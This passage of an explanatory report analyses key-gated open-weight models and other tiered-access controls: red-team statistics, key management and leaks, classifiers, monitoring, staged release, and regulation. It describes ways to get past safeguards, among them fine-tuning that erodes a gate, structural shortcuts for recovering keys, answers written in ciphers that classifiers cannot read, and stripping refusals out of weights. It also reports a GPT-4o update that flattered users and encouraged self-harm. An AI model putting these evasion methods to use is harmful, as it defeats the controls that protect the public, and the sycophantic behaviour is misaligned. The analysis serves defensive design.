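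A test result applies only to the version tested. Li and Kim fine-tuned the medical version of SudoLM on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, as an owner might in an ordinary update. Its accuracy at separating authorised from unauthorised questions fell from 93% to 71.5%, although the fine-tuning was not an attack. A developer that hosts its model should repeat the test after each update, after adding a tier, and when someone publishes a relevant attack. A developer that releases the weights can't retest every version that users make, so it should test the most common modifications before release.

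### What a series of failed attacks can prove

Suppose that an attempt to open a gate succeeds with probability $p$, and that attempts are independent. The chance that $n$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^n$. The highest success rate still compatible with no successes, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If all 300 attempts fail, the upper limit $p$ on the success rate is 0.99%. To lower the limit to 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 failures and no successes.

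Even a 1% success rate can be too high, because an attacker who makes 69 independent attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. On a hosted service, the operator can reduce this risk by closing the accounts of users who keep trying. The acceptable rate therefore depends on how many attempts an attacker could make before the operator noticed.

Attempts are often not independent. If testers try ten methods in 30 slightly different versions each, and all versions of a method succeed or fail together, the 300 attempts count as only ten. The upper limit is then about 26% instead of 1%. Testers should therefore report how many methods they tried as well as the total number of attempts.

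The limit also applies only to attempts like those in the test. In the partial-key experiment, each level had 100 random draws. If none of the draws at a given level opened the gate, the success rate for random selections of that size is at most about 3%, but this gives no limit for a guided search. Likewise, 300 failed jailbreaks written by hand give no limit for prompts that a program has optimised against a copy of the model.

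An attacker needs to recover a key from published weights only once, because the key then opens every copy of that release. The success rate per attempt is therefore often the wrong measure, and testers learn more from 20 different approaches than from 300 attempts with one of them. The risk also grows with the number of attackers. If 1,000 groups work independently on a popular model and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a method that recovers the key, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

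## Who should hold a key, and what happens when one leaks?

Even a gate that resists every attack opens for anyone with a working key. The developer therefore has to choose key holders carefully and plan for one of them to lose the key, sell it or lend it to a colleague.

Organisations that use encryption have long had the same problem. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025) describes how to look after a secret key from its creation to its destruction. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued it in December 2025 as a draft revision of the 2020 version (Barker, 2020). A TLM key does not encrypt anything, so the guidance applies only by analogy, but many of its rules concern people, copies and records, and those carry over well.

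### From generation to destruction

A TLM developer has to generate the key before pretraining, whereas a hosted service can create a credential when it approves a user. The training software needs the key whenever it runs the keyed configuration. Pretraining the 650M model took about three and a half days on eight GPUs. For a much larger model, the key could sit on a training cluster for months, where many engineers might be able to read it. Barker and Barker recommend that people never see a secret key in readable form and that the organisation track every access to it. A TLM developer has to apply both rules to the training cluster.

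Barker and Barker also forbid using a manufacturer's test keys in real operation. The key to TLM-70M, which McGill-NLP published alongside the weights, is effectively a test key and protects no private capability. A company that wanted a real gate would have to pretrain its own model with its own key.

The organisation keeps an inventory of the long-term keys it stores. The inventory lists who owns or shares each key and when it expires, but normally leaves out the key itself, so someone who steals the list can't use it to open anything. A TLM developer also needs a backup, because losing the only copy of the key could lock it out of its own keyed configuration, but each backup is another copy that somebody could steal.

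The organisation checks an applicant's identity before issuing a key and records who received it. Barker and Barker observe that the strength of the whole system often depends on this check. They call the time for which a key is authorised its cryptoperiod, and suggest less than two years for keys that grant access, mainly because the risk of somebody getting hold of a key grows with time. A server can enforce this limit by refusing an expired credential, but nothing enforces an expiry date on a TLM key, because the holder's own computer makes the swaps.

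Rotation means replacing a key with a new one. Barker and Barker require the new key to be independent of the old one, since a thief with the old key could otherwise derive the new one if they knew the method. Rotating a TLM's key means repeating both the pretraining and the private fine-tuning, because applying a new rearrangement to the finished model would damage it.

Spare keys might reduce the work of replacing a leaked one. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, pretraining the 180M model took about 16 hours with three keys and 12 hours with one. If the first key leaked, the developer could return to the pretrained model, train the private capability behind a spare key and publish new weights. This is an inference from the paper's multi-tier experiments, which did not test it. The spare key would protect only what was new in the second release, because anyone with the leaked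 key could still unlock the old weights.

Revocation works only if someone checks the key before accepting it. When an organisation revokes a shared key, it notifies the key's users, often by adding the key to a list of compromised keys. A server can also delete its own copy. Someone running a TLM at home doesn't have to consult any list or server, so the developer can't revoke the key. The film industry had a similar problem in 2007, when people published a 16-byte key that could unlock HD DVD and Blu-ray films already on sale. The licensing body could change the key for new discs, but the published key still opened the old ones.

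At the end of a key's life, the organisation destroys every copy. Barker and Barker warn that deleting a file may leave recoverable traces, and suggest recording who shares a key so that the organisation can find all the copies later. Even destroying every copy of a TLM key would leave the locked capability in every published file, where an attacker could keep looking for a way to unlock it.

### Which kinds of access can a developer take back?

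The table compares a hosted credential, a TLM key, and a third arrangement in which the developer publishes a model without the restricted capability and sends vetted users the missing module or adapter. The entries for the TLM key and the module are inferences from how those designs work.

| | Hosted credential | Withheld module | TLM permutation key |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user holds | A login or token | Extra weights | A list of swaps |
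| Can it be tied to one user? | Yes | Partly, if the developer marks each copy | Not by default, because everyone in a tier has the same key |
| Can the developer trace a leak? | Usually, from the server's logs | Only if the mark survives | Rarely |
| Can the developer replace it? | Yes, at once | Yes, but the old module still works | Only with a new release, and the old key still opens the old one |
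| Can the developer revoke it? | Yes | No, once a user has a copy | No |

The withheld module offers little more protection than the TLM key after a leak. But if the developer finds a serious danger before sending the module to anyone, it can remove the restricted capability by deleting the module.

Locket (He et al.) does not use passwords because users can extract them from a model's weights and share them. Locket's customers can still share a login or lose the token that identifies them, but the provider can see when one account is used from many places and close it.

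### How small is a TLM key, and how many are possible?

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* compares the key with a low-rank adapter that has 1% as many parameters as the model. The adapter matched the keyed 180M model's performance in Spanish.

| Model size | Key | Adapter | Adapter size ÷ key size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180M | 5.85 KiB | 3 MiB | About 560 |
| 650M | 12.71 KiB | 11 MiB | About 860 |
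| 1B | 16.70 KiB | 16 MiB | About 1,000 |
| 100B | 265.58 KiB | 1.9 GiB | About 7,400 |
| 200B | 539.06 KiB | 3.7 GiB | About 7,100 |

The key sizes assume the most compact encoding possible, and the researchers' actual key files are larger. The last two rows are projections because the researchers didn't train TLMs with 100 or 200 billion parameters.

A small key is easy to send to authorised users and just as easy to copy. The 650M model's key would fit in five QR codes, which a person could photograph in a few seconds. That model's adapter is hardly more difficult to steal, since it is 11 MiB and fits in an email. The size difference matters more at 200 billion parameters, where a company that monitors its network for large transfers might notice someone sending out the 3.7 GiB adapter, but the half-megabyte key looks like any other attachment.

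The paper calculates the key's size from the number of possible keys. If a model has $N$ slots (neurons, for example) and a key makes $k$ swaps, the number of keys is

$$M(N,k) = \frac{N!}{(N-2k)!\;2^k\;k!}$$

With six slots and two swaps, there are 15 ways to choose the four slots to swap and three ways to pair them, which gives 45 possible keys. For the 650M model, the number of possible keys has about 31,000 digits, compared with 39 for AES-128, a standard encryption method.

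This does not make a TLM safer than AES. The number of keys measures the work of trying them all, and a good attack avoids that work. Barker and Barker note that an encryption method can be weaker than its key length suggests because attackers have found shortcuts. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, yet people solve such ciphers as puzzles by looking for common letters. Nobody has proved either AES or the TLM secure, but cryptographers have publicly attacked AES for more than 25 years without finding a practical shortcut, while the TLM has existed only since June 2026.

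The formula also overstates the number of different locks. Suppose the six slots are neurons, two in each of three layers. A TLM swaps neurons only between layers, which leaves 30 of the 45 keys. A feed-forward block adds up the outputs of its neurons, so their order within a layer makes no difference. If a key exchanges both neurons of one layer with both neurons of another, either way of pairing them gives the same model. The 30 keys therefore produce only 27 different models.

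The same reasoning applies to the 180M model, which has 12 layers. An attacker who had identified all 1,756 keyed neurons would only have to work out which of the other 11 layers each belongs in. That leaves at most 11^1,756 possibilities, which is about 1,830 digits long, compared with more than 2,400 digits for the number of pairings. Both numbers are far too large to search exhaustively, but this shortcut uses only the basic structure of the network, and attackers may find better ones.

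### How likely is a leak?

If $n$ holders each have an independent chance $p$ of leaking the key in a year, the chance of at least one leak is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If each of 200 holders has a 1% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%. The 1% is assumed for illustration, not measured. The table shows how the risk grows with more holders and more time.

| Holders | At least one leak in one year | At least one leak in five years |
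|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 39% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |
| 200 | 87% | More than 99.9% |

With 200 holders, keeping the yearly risk of a leak below 5% would require each holder's risk to be below 0.026%, or about one leak in 3,900 years. Few laboratories could credibly promise that. Reducing the number of holders is more realistic. The developer should count everyone who can read the key, because a contract with one university may put copies on the computers of five researchers and in the university's backups.

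Leaks are not always independent. If many holders keep the key in the same commercial software, one flaw could expose every copy. If the average leak rate stays the same, a year without any leak is more likely when leaks happen together. But a developer that has overlooked the shared flaw has probably underestimated the average rate.

If the same 200 users had hosted credentials instead, they would also leak about two a year. If the operator took ten days to notice each leak and close the account, unauthorised people would have about 20 days of access a year, within those accounts' limits. After the first leak of a TLM key, anyone who obtains the key has access for as long as copies of the weights exist.

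A user of a higher TLM tier also needs the keys to all the lower ones, so more people hold the lower-tier keys. Suppose that 200 users have only the first tier, 40 have the first two, and ten have all three. Then 250 people hold the first key, 50 hold the second and ten hold the third. If each holder has a 1% chance of leaking a given key in a year, the yearly risks of a leak are about 92%, 39% and 10%. The most sensitive key is the least likely to leak, but a top-tier holder who leaks all their keys opens all three tiers. The developer should therefore vet those ten people most strictly.

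Barker and Barker advise designing a system so that the loss of one key exposes as little as possible. For a model with several restricted fields, this would mean a separate key for each field, since a virologist doesn't need offensive cyber skills. The published method for several tiers can't do this as it stands, because it trains only cumulative combinations, in which each tier includes the ones below it.

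### Whom should the developer trust?

For high-risk fields such as advanced bioengineering, Wybitul proposes that users confirm an email address at a recognised organisation and that an authorised representative confirm their affiliation. Companies that already verify identities would carry out these checks. The developer would publish the requirements so people could obtain the credentials before they needed them.

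An email address shows only that the applicant controls an account at the organisation, and the applicant could be an intern or an intruder. The representative's confirmation guards against an intruder, but neither check shows what the applicant intends to do. For a dangerous capability, the developer would also have to ask about the project, the supervisor and the security of the computers that will hold the key. Answering these questions takes time and requires the applicant to give up some privacy, and it is easier for a large institute than for an independent researcher.

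Even good vetting will sometimes miss an applicant who intends harm. Suppose that 1,000 people apply, five of them intend harm, and the checks catch each one independently with a probability of 90%. The chance that at least one gets a key is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If the same checks wrongly reject 5% of honest applicants, they also turn away about 50 legitimate researchers. Stricter checks would catch more of the people who intend harm but turn away more legitimate researchers.

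When someone leaves an organisation, Barker and Barker recommend removing that person's authorisations and keeping the records. They also advise against reusing the identifier soon afterwards, in case a new employee has the same name. A hosted service can follow this advice in full. A TLM developer can ask a departing researcher to delete the key but can't check that they have done so.

Wybitul would also log what verified users do, so that auditors can review it later. The developer can do this only on a hosted service. With a downloaded model, the developer vets the person once, before handing over the key, and learns nothing about how they then use the model.

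### Can technology keep a key from spreading?

**Secret sharing** divides a secret among several people so that a chosen number of them can rebuild it while any smaller group learns nothing. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. To require two people out of three, the developer picks a straight line at random that passes through the secret at $x = 0$, and gives each person one other point on it. With a secret of 7 and arithmetic that wraps around at 11, the line could be

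$$f(x) = 7 + 3x \pmod{11}$$

The three shares are $f(1)=10$, $f(2)=2$ and $f(3)=5$. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the secret. One share alone is compatible with every secret from 0 to 10.

Shamir sharing is safer than cutting the list of swaps into pieces, because a Shamir share contains no information about the correct swaps. Each piece of the list would tell its holder some of them, even though a partial TLM key gave almost no recall in the published test.

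Secret sharing suits the developer's backup of the key. If any three of five senior staff can restore the key, one dishonest employee can't steal it and one lost share doesn't destroy it. Secret sharing works less well for everyday use, because two or three people must take part each time someone wants to open the model. Rebuilding the key also puts all of it on one computer, and the person at that computer can copy it.

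**Tamper-resistant hardware** is meant to prevent that copying. A hardware security module stores keys and uses them internally, without exposing them to the rest of the computer. It can decrypt a message or sign a document, but it is far too small to run a large language model, so the key, or the weights that the key has rearranged, must leave the device.

In the current TLM software, applying the key rewrites the selected weights in the GPU's memory. A holder could save the result as an ordinary model file and pass that on without the key. Anyone who compared that file with the published one could also work out which weights the key swaps. The researchers suggest a more efficient version that leaves the weights in place and uses the key as a list of positions to read from, but the key would then be in memory.

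Some processors can encrypt their memory and prove to a distant server which software they are running. A developer could release the key only to such a processor and require it to request the key again at the start of each session. The developer could then stop a user's access by refusing the next request. Applying a key took less than 2 milliseconds for the 650M model and about 41 milliseconds for a model with 30 billion parameters, so applying it every session would add little delay.

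That would bring back a form of revocation, but only for users who use the approved hardware. They would have to buy that hardware and stay connected to the developer's server, which would remove much of the independence that makes open weights attractive. They would also have the machine and could attack it for years. If one of them extracted the key, it would work on any ordinary computer.

**Traitor tracing** is a way to try to find out who leaked a key. Benny Chor, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor introduced the idea in 1994 for uses such as pay television. Each subscriber gets a different key, but all the keys open the same broadcast. The broadcaster can examine a pirate decoder to identify a subscriber whose key went into it.

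A TLM could support a simple version, because some different keys produce the same model. The 180M model's key has 878 neuron swaps across 66 pairs of layers, or about 13 per pair if spread evenly. For a single pair of layers, the developer could match those neurons in 13! (about six billion) equivalent ways, which is more than enough to give each of 200 holders a different list of swaps.

Marking each holder's copy would probably identify a careless holder who posted the original file. A holder who understood the method could remove the mark by matching the neurons differently, and the key would work as well as before. The developer also has to find a leaked copy, which is unlikely if someone sells the key privately. Even an intact mark shows only whose copy leaked, and that holder may have been the victim of a theft.

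None of these methods stops an authorised user from asking the model for help with a weapon. Secret sharing could require a second person to approve each session, but that person would have to be honest and understand the work well enough to recognise misuse. A hosted service can at least record the requests and close the account. If a single misuse could cause a catastrophe, the developer should keep the capability on a server, even if red-teaming suggests that the gate in the weights is strong.

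## Which other controls should surround the gate?

A gate or a key can fail without the developer noticing. Developers use further controls to catch such failures early, limit the damage and block answers the gate should have withheld.

### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer gives access to a small group first and widens it as evidence comes in. OpenAI used the term in 2019, when it released GPT-2 over nine months, starting with weaker versions. *Staged release*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that for hosted models the term now loosely covers any release that starts narrow so the developer can find and fix problems. According to the post, this is probably not often necessary, because few releases advance the frontier by much. AISI's results on its ranges show that some releases in 2026 did advance it a lot, at least in cyber operations.

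Thinking Machines describes a staged release in which a limited group uses the hosted model first, the public then uses it under monitoring, and the developer publishes the weights last, if at all. Before publishing the weights, the developer can also offer a fine-tuning service, which lets users retrain the model on the provider's servers. This stage is especially useful for a gated model because the developer can see what retraining does to the gate while it can still close accounts. Casper and colleagues expect that a developer at this stage will usually not restrict the training data, since it wants to see realistic misuse. If the gate protects a dangerous capability, leaving the data unrestricted is sensible only when the developer has vetted the users.

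Staged release addresses problems that nobody thought to test for. Developers can show that it works with a record of problems found at one stage and fixed before the next, judged by criteria they wrote in advance. A stage without incidents is only limited evidence of safety. If 1,000 users cause no serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% per user at 95% confidence, which would mean 3,000 incidents among a million users. If the developer has vetted the first users, they are also more trustworthy than the public. And attackers who expect the weights to be released can wait, then work unobserved. Staged release is therefore better at revealing accidents and giving defenders time than at revealing determined attackers.

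The Chinese company Z.ai staged the release of its open-weight model GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, wider hosted access followed, and Z.ai published the weights after completing its safety evaluations (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026). The extra evaluation took two weeks, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Z.ai credits the model with finding 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, according to ilsoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI*. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix one flaw before publishing it, so two weeks gave defenders little time to prepare. Tse and colleagues present the release as a good example, but three of the framework's contributors work at Z.ai.

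### Classifiers, monitoring and rate limits

An input classifier checks a request before it reaches the model, and an output classifier checks the answer before it reaches the user. Either can stop expert virology from getting out through a broken gate. Wybitul proposes three responses for an output classifier that is linked to credentials:

- If the classifier is confident that an answer contains advanced virology and the user lacks the credential, the service refuses and explains which verification the user needs.
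- If the classifier is unsure, the user gets the answer, but the service logs more detail and reviews it later.
- Verified users get the answer without interruption, and the service logs it.

The second response is too lenient for the most dangerous fields, because the service can't take back an answer once the user has it. In those fields, the service should refuse when the classifier is unsure.

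A classifier has to be fast, so it is often less capable than the model it checks. An attacker can exploit this by asking for the answer in a cipher that the model can write but the classifier can't read. Wybitul suggests building the detector into the model instead. The developer would train a separate virology module, and the service would check the user's credentials whenever the model switched that module on. This would close the gap in ability between the classifier and the model, but the proposal is still theoretical.

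To show that a classifier works, the developer has to measure both how often it misses harmful requests and how often it blocks harmless ones. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and 100 of them are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others will block 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless. A test set in which half the requests are harmful would hide this problem, so the developer should measure false alarms on ordinary traffic.

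Monitoring means searching the logs for signs of misuse across many requests. It can catch an attacker who splits a harmful question into routine ones, a tactic that a classifier checking one answer at a time will probably miss. It can also reveal misuse by someone with a valid credential. The developer can test monitoring by having staff simulate misuse from ordinary accounts without telling the monitoring team. Useful measures are how many of these accounts the team finds, how long it takes to find them, and how much restricted material the staff obtain before they are found.

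Monitoring matters most against people who keep trying. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $s$, and that the operator detects each attempt with probability $d$ and closes the account. The chance that the attacker succeeds before losing the account is

$$\frac{s}{s+d-sd}$$

If 1% of attempts succeed and the operator detects 10% of all attempts, an attacker who keeps trying until detected has about a 9% chance of succeeding. If the operator detects half, the chance falls to about 2%. But an attacker with ten accounts and a 9% chance on each has about a 62% chance of succeeding at least once. Monitoring therefore depends on identity checks that make new accounts hard to get.

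A rate limit caps how many requests an account can make or how much computing it can use. This gives the monitoring team time, though it doesn't make any single attempt less likely to succeed. At 20 requests a day, an automated search that needs 3,000 attempts takes 150 days. Rate limits work best against long attacks, such as the 15-hour runs in which GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest range, and do little against someone who needs one good answer about a virus. To test the limits fairly, the developer should give red-teamers several accounts and measure how far they get within the limits. The developer should also count the honest users who reach the limit, since people who look for flaws to fix them run the same long jobs.

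### Licences, contracts and incident plans

A licence sets conditions for using the model, but it does little to stop people who ignore it. *Beyond the Binary* cites reports that Chinese researchers used Meta's Llama for military purposes even though its licence prohibited this. Tse and colleagues add that the restrictions often don't carry over when people upload modified versions of a model.

Licences work better on companies that have something to lose. GLM-5.3's licence requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service. This covers the largest cloud companies but not small hosts, which someone planning harm would probably prefer. A contract with an institute that holds a key can go further, requiring it to report a lost key within a day and to allow inspections, whose results show whether the contract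 works.

An incident plan specifies in advance who makes decisions, whom they warn and what they switch off. In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues point out that the company cannot do this with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

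An open-weight developer can still remove the official files, which makes the model harder to find, and warn the people who would have to deal with the misuse. For a virology capability, these include companies that make DNA to order, because they can check orders for dangerous sequences. A developer can test its plan with an unannounced drill that simulates a key leak, timing how long staff take to close the affected access and reach everyone who needs to be warned. For an open-weight model, the drill should happen before release, while the developer can still change its mind.

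### What survives publication of the weights

| Control | Failure it addresses | Hosted release | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Problems that tests missed | Works, and the developer can narrow access again | Works only until the weights are public |
| Input and output classifiers | Restricted answers that get past the gate | Work | Users can delete them |
| Logging and monitoring | Misuse spread over many requests, stolen credentials | Work | Do not reach private copies |
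| Rate limits | Long or automated attacks | Work | Do not reach private copies |
| Licence and contract terms | Careless or forbidden use by known organisations | Work, and the operator can cut off violators | Work only through the courts |
| Outside review | Weak tests and overlooked flaws | Works, and can be repeated after updates | Works for the version reviewed |
| Incident plan | A slow or confused response | Works, and can include a shutdown | Limited to warnings and removal of the official files |

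Publishing a classifier with the weights is still worthwhile, because companies that build honest products on the model can use it to prevent accidents. Tse and colleagues also note that a published classifier deters unsophisticated attackers. But they point out that a skilled team can strip the safeguards from a model and post the result for everyone else to use. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable safeguards.

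Some monitoring is possible at other points, though none of it covers a person who runs a copy at home. Websites that distribute models can check who downloads them, and companies that run open models for customers can look for abuse. A developer can also study misuse of similar hosted models to learn what people may be doing with downloaded ones.

### When two controls fail together

Suppose that a gate and an output classifier each stop 90% of attempts. If their failures are independent, 10% of attempts get past the gate and the classifier misses a tenth of those, so 1% get through. If the same attempts defeat both, 10% get through and the classifier adds nothing. When each control alone lets through a share $p$, the share that gets past both is

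$$P = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two kinds of failure, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always happen together. With $p$ at 0.1, 5.5% of attempts get through if the correlation is 0.5. If it is 0.1, 1.9% get through, almost twice the 1% that would if the failures were independent.

Failures of the two controls are likely to be somewhat correlated. If the developer trained both mainly on English examples, a request in a rare language may defeat both. A stolen credential opens the gate and, in Wybitul's scheme, also makes the service deliver answers that the classifier has flagged, so a single theft defeats both controls. Attackers will also look for other methods that defeat both.

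A developer can measure the correlation between gate and classifier failures by trying 1,000 attacks on the gate with the classifier switched off, then running the successful ones past the classifier. If 100 attacks beat the gate and the classifier misses 10% of harmful requests, independent failures would let about ten attacks through both controls, or 1% of all attempts. If 60 get through instead, the rate is 6%. Testing the classifier on a separate set of harmful requests would not reveal the correlation, because those requests were not selected for beating the gate.

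This test requires more attempts when the gate is better. Testers would need about 100,000 attempts to collect 100 successful attacks on a gate that stops 99.9% of attempts. Without the test, the developer should assume that the second control adds little. In an open-weight release, the user can delete the classifier, so up to 10% of attempts get through regardless of the correlation.

### What restrictions cost legitimate users

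Hosted controls also burden legitimate users. To use a hosted model, a hospital has to send its data to someone else's server, which privacy rules may forbid, and a clinic without reliable internet may not be able to use it at all. Monitoring further reduces privacy because the operator keeps a record of requests, and a vaccine laboratory may not want its unpublished ideas in a company's logs. The operator can also raise its prices or refuse service. Hugging Face, for example, had its forensic work blocked by safeguards.

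Microsoft (2026) published an open letter that makes a partly economic case for open weights. The letter compares them to open-source software, which gave engineers and entrepreneurs a shared foundation to build on, and argues for more competition and for giving users more control over the technology they rely on.

Thinking Machines points out that researchers know how shallow refusals are only because they could study open weights. They found, for example, that they could remove refusals by changing a single direction in a model's internal signals. Outsiders need the same access to find similar weaknesses in a gate, but they don't need a dangerous model. A developer could publish a large TLM with something harmless behind the gate and invite people to break it, which would also show whether the design works at a realistic size.

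Most of the benefits of openness come from the general model, not the dangerous capability, so a developer can keep most of them by publishing a model without that capability and hosting the full version for vetted users. This mainly disadvantages vetted researchers who need the restricted capability on their own machines, but their loss is much smaller than the loss from closing the whole model.

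### Tiers for releasing weights

*Beyond the Binary* proposes a middle way between open and closed release, in which how far a model is opened depends on credible evidence that its risks can be managed. Most models would remain free to download. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as they now apply for sensitive health data from the UK Biobank. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, without access to its weights. A model that is unsafe under all these arrangements would stay closed. The proposal leaves the thresholds and tests to AI safety institutes and specialists.

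One dishonest or careless researcher can leak a restricted download, just as they can leak a TLM key. Restricted downloads are still somewhat safer than a published TLM, since attackers can't study the weights until someone leaks them.

Tse and colleagues sort releases into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even if someone maliciously modifies the model, so the developer publishes the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer limits access, for example to vetted users or a hosted service. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. Under this framework, the developer judges a model by what a well-resourced group could extract from the weights. For a TLM, this means judging the public file as if it were the keyed configuration unless there is strong evidence that the gate resists attack, and no such evidence exists yet for any TLM.

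The zones also depend on how well society can cope with misuse, so the same model could be too dangerous one year and acceptable the next. Taking this into account is sensible, but society's ability to cope is hard to measure. Tse and colleagues would also compare each model with those already available, and they warn that small increases in risk compound. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 5% raise it by 63% in total. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it has not settled what evidence should let a model move to the next stage or what should stop it.

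### Problems that researchers have not solved

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in five groups, and most of them affect gated models.

- Training data: filtering works well for some fields, but researchers don't know whether it can separate closely related skills such as attacking and defending computers. One attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective.
- Resistance to tampering: designers often report that their defences survive thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but other teams have usually broken them within a few hundred. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.
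- Tests of tampering: nobody knows which combination of attacks a developer has to try. Most tests use fine-tuning and leave out methods such as merging models or removing parts of them.
- Staged deployment: a developer could publish most of a model and keep some layers on a server, but this slows the model down, and attackers can easily reconstruct a small private part, at least in small models. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to protect a TLM by hosting only its small set of tier parameters. Another option, running the model on encrypted data, is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters.
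- Tracing: researchers can mark a model's weights or infer which model it descends from, but they still struggle to make marks that are both hard to notice and hard to remove.

### Outside review and the law

In an outside review, people with no stake in the release check the developer's evidence, including its red-teaming of the gate. The best sign that a review works is that the reviewers find flaws the developer missed and the developer fixes them or delays the release. Voluntary testing is still poor. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, examined 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one followed all four evaluation practices they recommend, and most followed none.

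Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers of frontier models to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York have no such requirement, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, not whether its models are safe. A developer can deploy a model before the audit, as long as it has published a summary of its own risk assessment and of any part outsiders played in it.

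Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate the most advanced general-purpose models, fine their providers and order a model's withdrawal. Withdrawing an open-weight model could only end official downloads. According to the Commission, a voluntary code of practice helps developers comply with the Act, and its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Developers who sign it must send a safety report to the EU's AI Office before they put a model on the market and report some serious incidents within two days, according to the law firm BCLP. Another law firm, Gilbert + Tobin, lists staged access among the code's examples of safety measures. The developer first offers a hosted model to registered users, then widens access after successful monitoring.

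That example is the closest thing to tiers in these rules, and none of the duties described here is specific to gates or keys. A developer could therefore pass an Illinois audit even if nobody had attacked its gate. But LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) explains that large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework. If a developer's framework included red-teaming of the gate and rules for storing keys, the auditor would have a reason to check both.

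## How do developers control tiered access today?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer different levels of access to their strongest models through hosted services. Each service checks a user's account to determine how much of the model that account can use, and none gives users a key that changes the model. The restrictions mainly cover offensive cyber work, and Anthropic's also cover parts of biology.

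The access programmes are new. OpenAI started a pilot for cyber defenders in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026) and now runs it as Daybreak. In April, Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing so that they could prepare their defences first. Thinking Machines compares this to the private warning that a software maker gets before a researcher publishes a flaw. Google launched its Fairwind Program on 2 September for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, counts more than 650 partners.

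### Where the gates sit

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released one model as both Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which is for vetted users. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic had done the same in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Nachez's *Same model, different safeguards* reports that Anthropic describes the containment layer as an overlay that it applies when the model runs. Anyone who stole the weights would therefore have the capabilities of Mythos.

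The gate for cyber requests has two stages. A probe reads the model's internal signals on all traffic and passes anything that looks related to cyber operations to a second model, a trained classifier that uses the probe's result to help decide whether to block the exchange. On most interfaces, flagged requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, which answers instead. At the June launch, Fable 5 also redirected certain requests about biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

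Anthropic found that the classifiers fired consistently in all its cyber capability tests. It concludes that Fable 5.1 is no more useful for cyber tasks than Opus 4.8, and it published no separate capability scores for Fable 5.1. That is reasonable for the tasks in the tests, but Fable 5.1 also looks for vulnerabilities in source code for anyone who asks. It blocks these searches only in compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more typical of attackers, although attackers can read open-source code as easily as defenders can. Because the full model does the source-code work, Opus 4.8's scores don't measure this part of the residual capability.

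OpenAI controls tiered access mainly through refusals. The general version of GPT-6 Astra reviews code for security but doesn't create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Approved users get what OpenAI calls reduced refusals.

The highest tier also includes specialised models. GPT-5.6-Cyber is a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI trained to find unknown flaws, chain them into attacks and refuse fewer risky requests, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*. The extra training in finding and exploiting flaws may matter less than reducing refusals. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports that the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced refusals did best on ExploitBench when agents had 300 turns, though its lead narrowed at 600.

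Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September 2026. Google gave Fairwind defenders and its own teams a version without cyber guardrails, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). Other users, starting with paying API customers and Google AI Ultra subscribers, would get Argon once Google had strengthened the safeguards.

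A developer can also restrict the task instead of the user. Claude Security, a product that runs on Mythos 5.1, scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to review. Every Claude Enterprise customer can use it, although direct access to Mythos 5.1 requires vetting. The product gives these customers no open-ended chat in which they could ask the model for an attack.

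### Who gets through

OpenAI publishes the most detailed rules. Daybreak's Blue tier is for defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking patches. The Red tier adds attacks, such as penetration tests, on systems that the user has permission to test. The table shows how the tiers applied to some models at the end of November 2026, according to OpenAI's help page.

| Model | No approval | Blue | Red |
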